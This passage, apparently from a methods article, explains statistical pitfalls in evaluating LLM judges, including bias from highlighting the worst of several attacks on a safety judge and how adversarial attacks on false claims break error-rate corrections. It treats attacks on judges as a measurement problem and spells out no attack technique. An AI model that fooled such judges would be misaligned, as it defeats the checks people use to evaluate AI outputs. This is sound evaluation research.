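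Running the judge several times on each claim removes some randomness, but adding new claims usually helps more. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Four runs on each of 100 questions then give the same precision as one run on each of 200 questions. More runs per question can't reduce the variance below a third of its single-run value, because the remainder comes from the choice of questions. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help in this example, because each answer becomes either always right or always wrong and the variance stays the same as with one ordinary run.

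### The worst of several attacks

Papers often test several attacks and highlight the one that did the most damage. That attack's estimate is biased, because the lowest of several results tends to be low partly by chance. Suppose five attacks all leave a judge with a true AUROC of 0.55, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.055, as it would with about 55 true and 55 false claims. The lowest of five independent estimates falls 1.16 standard errors below the true value on average:

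0.55 − 1.16 × 0.055 = 0.486

The bias grows with the number of attacks:

| Attacks tested | Average of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.519 |
| 5 | 0.486 |
| 10 | 0.465 |
| 20 | 0.447 |

With five attacks, there is a 63% chance that at least one estimate falls below 0.5. A paper could then report that an attack made the judge worse than guessing, although none did. Using the same claims for every attack reduces the bias because the estimates then share much of their random error. If their correlation is 0.8, the lowest of the five averages 0.52.

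*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.64 for JailJudge across five attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, and the same calculation applies to them. If each figure came from 137 responses, the average for the paper, and JailJudge had the same true AUROC on all five attacks, the highest and lowest figures would still differ by at least 0.16 about one time in seven. The figures are therefore weak evidence that JailJudge performs worse on some of these attacks than on others.

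A researcher can avoid the bias by choosing the worst attack on one half of the claims and measuring its effect on the other half, though this widens the interval. The researcher can also report every attack and correct for multiple comparisons by using a stricter test for each one. In a paper on *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, Chandrahas (2026) argues that this correction must cover every comparison made, including unreported ones. When Chandrahas compared nine models' published scores on MMLU, an exam with 14,042 questions, and corrected for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant.

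The case is different when an attacker tries several rewrites of each claim and keeps the most effective one, as in Leite and colleagues' worst-case figures. The extra damage is then mostly real, because the attacker would gain the same advantage on new claims.

### Correcting a measured rate

Researchers often use a judge to estimate what share of claims is true, or what share of a model's answers is correct. The judge's errors bias that share, as the section on yes-or-no verdicts explained for comparisons between models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, correct it with two rates that they estimate from human-labelled claims. Sensitivity is the true-positive rate, and specificity is the share of false claims that the judge correctly rejects, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. The formula,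 which dates from 1978, is:

corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. Suppose half of the claims are true. Without an attack, the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. An attack on the false claims lowers specificity to 0.7 and leaves sensitivity unchanged. The judge now accepts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of the claims. Using the rates measured under attack recovers the right answer:

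(0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50%

Using the clean rates gives:

(0.6 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%

The wrong correction is less accurate than no correction. It doesn't account for the extra acceptances caused by the attack, and dividing by J then increases the error from 10 points to 12.5.

The corrected share is uncertain for two reasons, because the test contains a limited number of claims and the two rates come from a limited number of labels. With n test claims, m₁ labelled true claims and m₀ labelled false ones, its approximate standard error is:

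SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] ÷ J

Here p is the reported share and θ the corrected one. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval when there are few labels. For 1,000 test claims and 100 labels of each kind, the results are:

| Rates used for the correction | Estimated share of true claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 57% to 63% |
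| Clean | 62.5% | 56% to 70% |
| Under attack | 50% | 39% to 60% |

The two intervals that exclude the true value of 50% are the narrower ones. The researcher cannot tell from the calculation that the clean rates no longer apply.

Because the correction divides by J, weaker judges also need more human labels to correct. In this example, the corrected judge has an interval of about ± 10 points with 200 human labels. If people instead labelled 200 random claims from the attacked set, those labels alone would give an interval of ± 7 points. Lee and colleagues show that when half the claims in a test are true, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 0.854 on both to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited judge verdicts. According to their conference poster, none of the judges they evaluated on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of responses,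 was accurate enough.

### Where to spend the labels

Labels for true and false claims aren't equally useful. If most of the claims in a test are false, errors on false claims have the greatest effect on the reported share, so specificity needs the more precise estimate. For judges with fairly low error rates, Lee and colleagues derive this rule:

m₀ ÷ m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity)]

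Suppose 10% of the claims are true and the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. The judge marks 18% of the claims as true, and the rule assigns about 164 of 200 labels to false claims. This reduces the uncertainty from the labels by about 20% compared with labeling 100 of each. In the attack example above, the rule gives 107 false claims and 93 true ones, so an even split does almost as well.

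The rule requires rough error rates in advance, which Lee and colleagues get from a pilot sample of about 10 true and 10 false claims. It also requires a way to find true and false claims separately, which is easy when researchers write the claims themselves. Choosing claims by the judge's verdicts would distort the estimated error rates, as happened when *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that another judge had flagged.

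Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a judge sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7. Intervals based on the uncorrected share almost never contained the true value, except at a few values where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. These intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish between models of similar quality.

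### Which changes the correction can handle

The paper's proof covers only one kind of distribution shift, although its abstract states that the corrected estimate "remains unbiased under distribution shift". The share of true claims may differ between the labelled set and the test set, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity must stay the same. An attack that makes false claims more convincing changes specificity, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Even under the shift that the proof covers, the estimate is exactly unbiased only if sensitivity and specificity are known. If they are estimated, a small bias remains and shrinks as the number of labels grows.

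Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity can still give the right share of true claims when that share differs between the labelled and test sets. Prediction-powered inference, a common alternative, takes the reported share and adds the average difference between human labels and the judge's verdicts in the labelled set. Suppose both sets are under the same attack, but 80% of the labelled claims are true, compared with 50% of the test claims. The judge accepts 78% of the labelled claims, so prediction-powered inference adds 2 points to the reported 60% and gets 62%. The correction with sensitivity and specificity still gives 50%. Correcting an attack success rate by the judge's precision has the same weakness as prediction-powered inference.

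If the labelled claims are a random sample of the test claims, the shares match and both methods work. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that improved versions of prediction-powered inference gave narrow intervals with about the right coverage, while uncorrected intervals never contained the true value when the judge was strongly biased.

The simplest way to correct for judge error on attacked claims is to label a sample of them. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups on which it behaves differently, such as short and long responses, then correcting each group's results and averaging them. Researchers could treat clean and attacked claims as two such groups. An operator who can't tell which claims are attacked would need to label a sample of the mixture the system receives, and label a new sample whenever the mixture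 changes.

The same problem affects comparisons. In the example, correcting the clean test gives 50% true claims, and correcting the attacked test with the same rates gives 62.5%. A researcher would conclude that the attacked set contained more true claims, when only the judge had changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines this bias for models that share one set of labels, and finds that the reliability of the correction depends on J and on how much J differs between the models. Schultzberg recommends using human labels from both versions of a product to estimate or bound the bias.

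When nobody can label the attacked claims, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If a judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, a reported share of 60% is compatible with a true share of 50% to 62.5%, before accounting for sampling error. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that corrects a judge's results only if the labelled data cover the cases in question and the judge is better than guessing, and otherwise reports a set of possible values. The paper leaves a trial with real agents and live judges to future work.

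### Statistical models of graders

Sensitivity and specificity summarise a judge with two numbers. A statistical model can also estimate how its scores depend on the item, the target model and other conditions. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose such models for automated graders. For scores from 1 to 10, they assume that each response has a position on an unobserved continuous scale, with cutpoints that divide the scale into the ten scores:

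position = average + grader effect + target-model effect + item effect + interactions

The grader effect measures how lenient or strict a judge is. An interaction captures a tendency that appears only in certain combinations, such as a judge favouring responses from its own model family. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every effect. It can also treat judges as members of a larger group, which makes better use of limited data on each judge.

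In one of the paper's examples, human and automated graders seem to disagree strongly. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is below zero, where zero is the level expected from chance. The model shows that the automated graders consistently give lower scores. Removing each grader's average leniency greatly increases agreement. Likewise, for a judge under attack, a new threshold can fix a uniform shift in scores but not a loss of ability to rank claims.

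Dubois and colleagues don't model attacks, but a researcher could add them as another condition. For yes-or-no verdicts, one version is:

log-odds of accepting a claim = b₀ + b₁ × true + b₂ × attacked + b₃ × true × attacked

"True" and "attacked" are 1 if they apply to the claim and 0 if not. In the example where the attack lowers specificity from 0.9 to 0.7, b₂ is 1.35, so the judge is more willing to accept false claims. The interaction b₃ is −1.35, so the gap between true and false claims shrinks from 4.39 to 3.04. If the attack had made the judge equally more willing to accept both kinds of claim, b₃ would be zero. Adding an effect for each original claim would account for the similarity between its rewrites.

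All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how the calculations work but don't test how well the statistical models describe real judges. The models compare judges with human graders, and a difference between the two doesn't show which is right.

### Reliability figures that describe the test

Some researchers borrow reliability statistics from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams. These statistics are attractive because they require no gold labels. Zhu (2026) warns in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that they can reflect properties of the test items even when they appear to measure the judge.

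Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against checklists of ten points, and calculated each statistic twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from error-free gold verdicts. KR-20 measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. The dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy concern whether an answer passes, which here requires at least five points.

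| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Accuracy against gold labels | 0.928 | 1 |

The judge scores as well as or better than a perfect grader on all three borrowed statistics. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality. Errors that occur together can also raise KR-20. Spreading the judge's errors at random would have given a KR-20 of about 0.47, so the real pattern of errors made the judge look more reliable. An attack that persuades a judge to accept several points in the same answer could have a similar effect.

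Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on gold verdicts, and reporting the judge's two error rates with intervals that allow for clustering. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer (95% interval 5.5% to 15.5%) and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. The intervals are wide because the answers covered only 13 questions. Zhu also excluded 30 of the 210 answers because the judge's output was unreadable. Counting those as errors would lower the accuracy in the table from 0.928 to 0.795.
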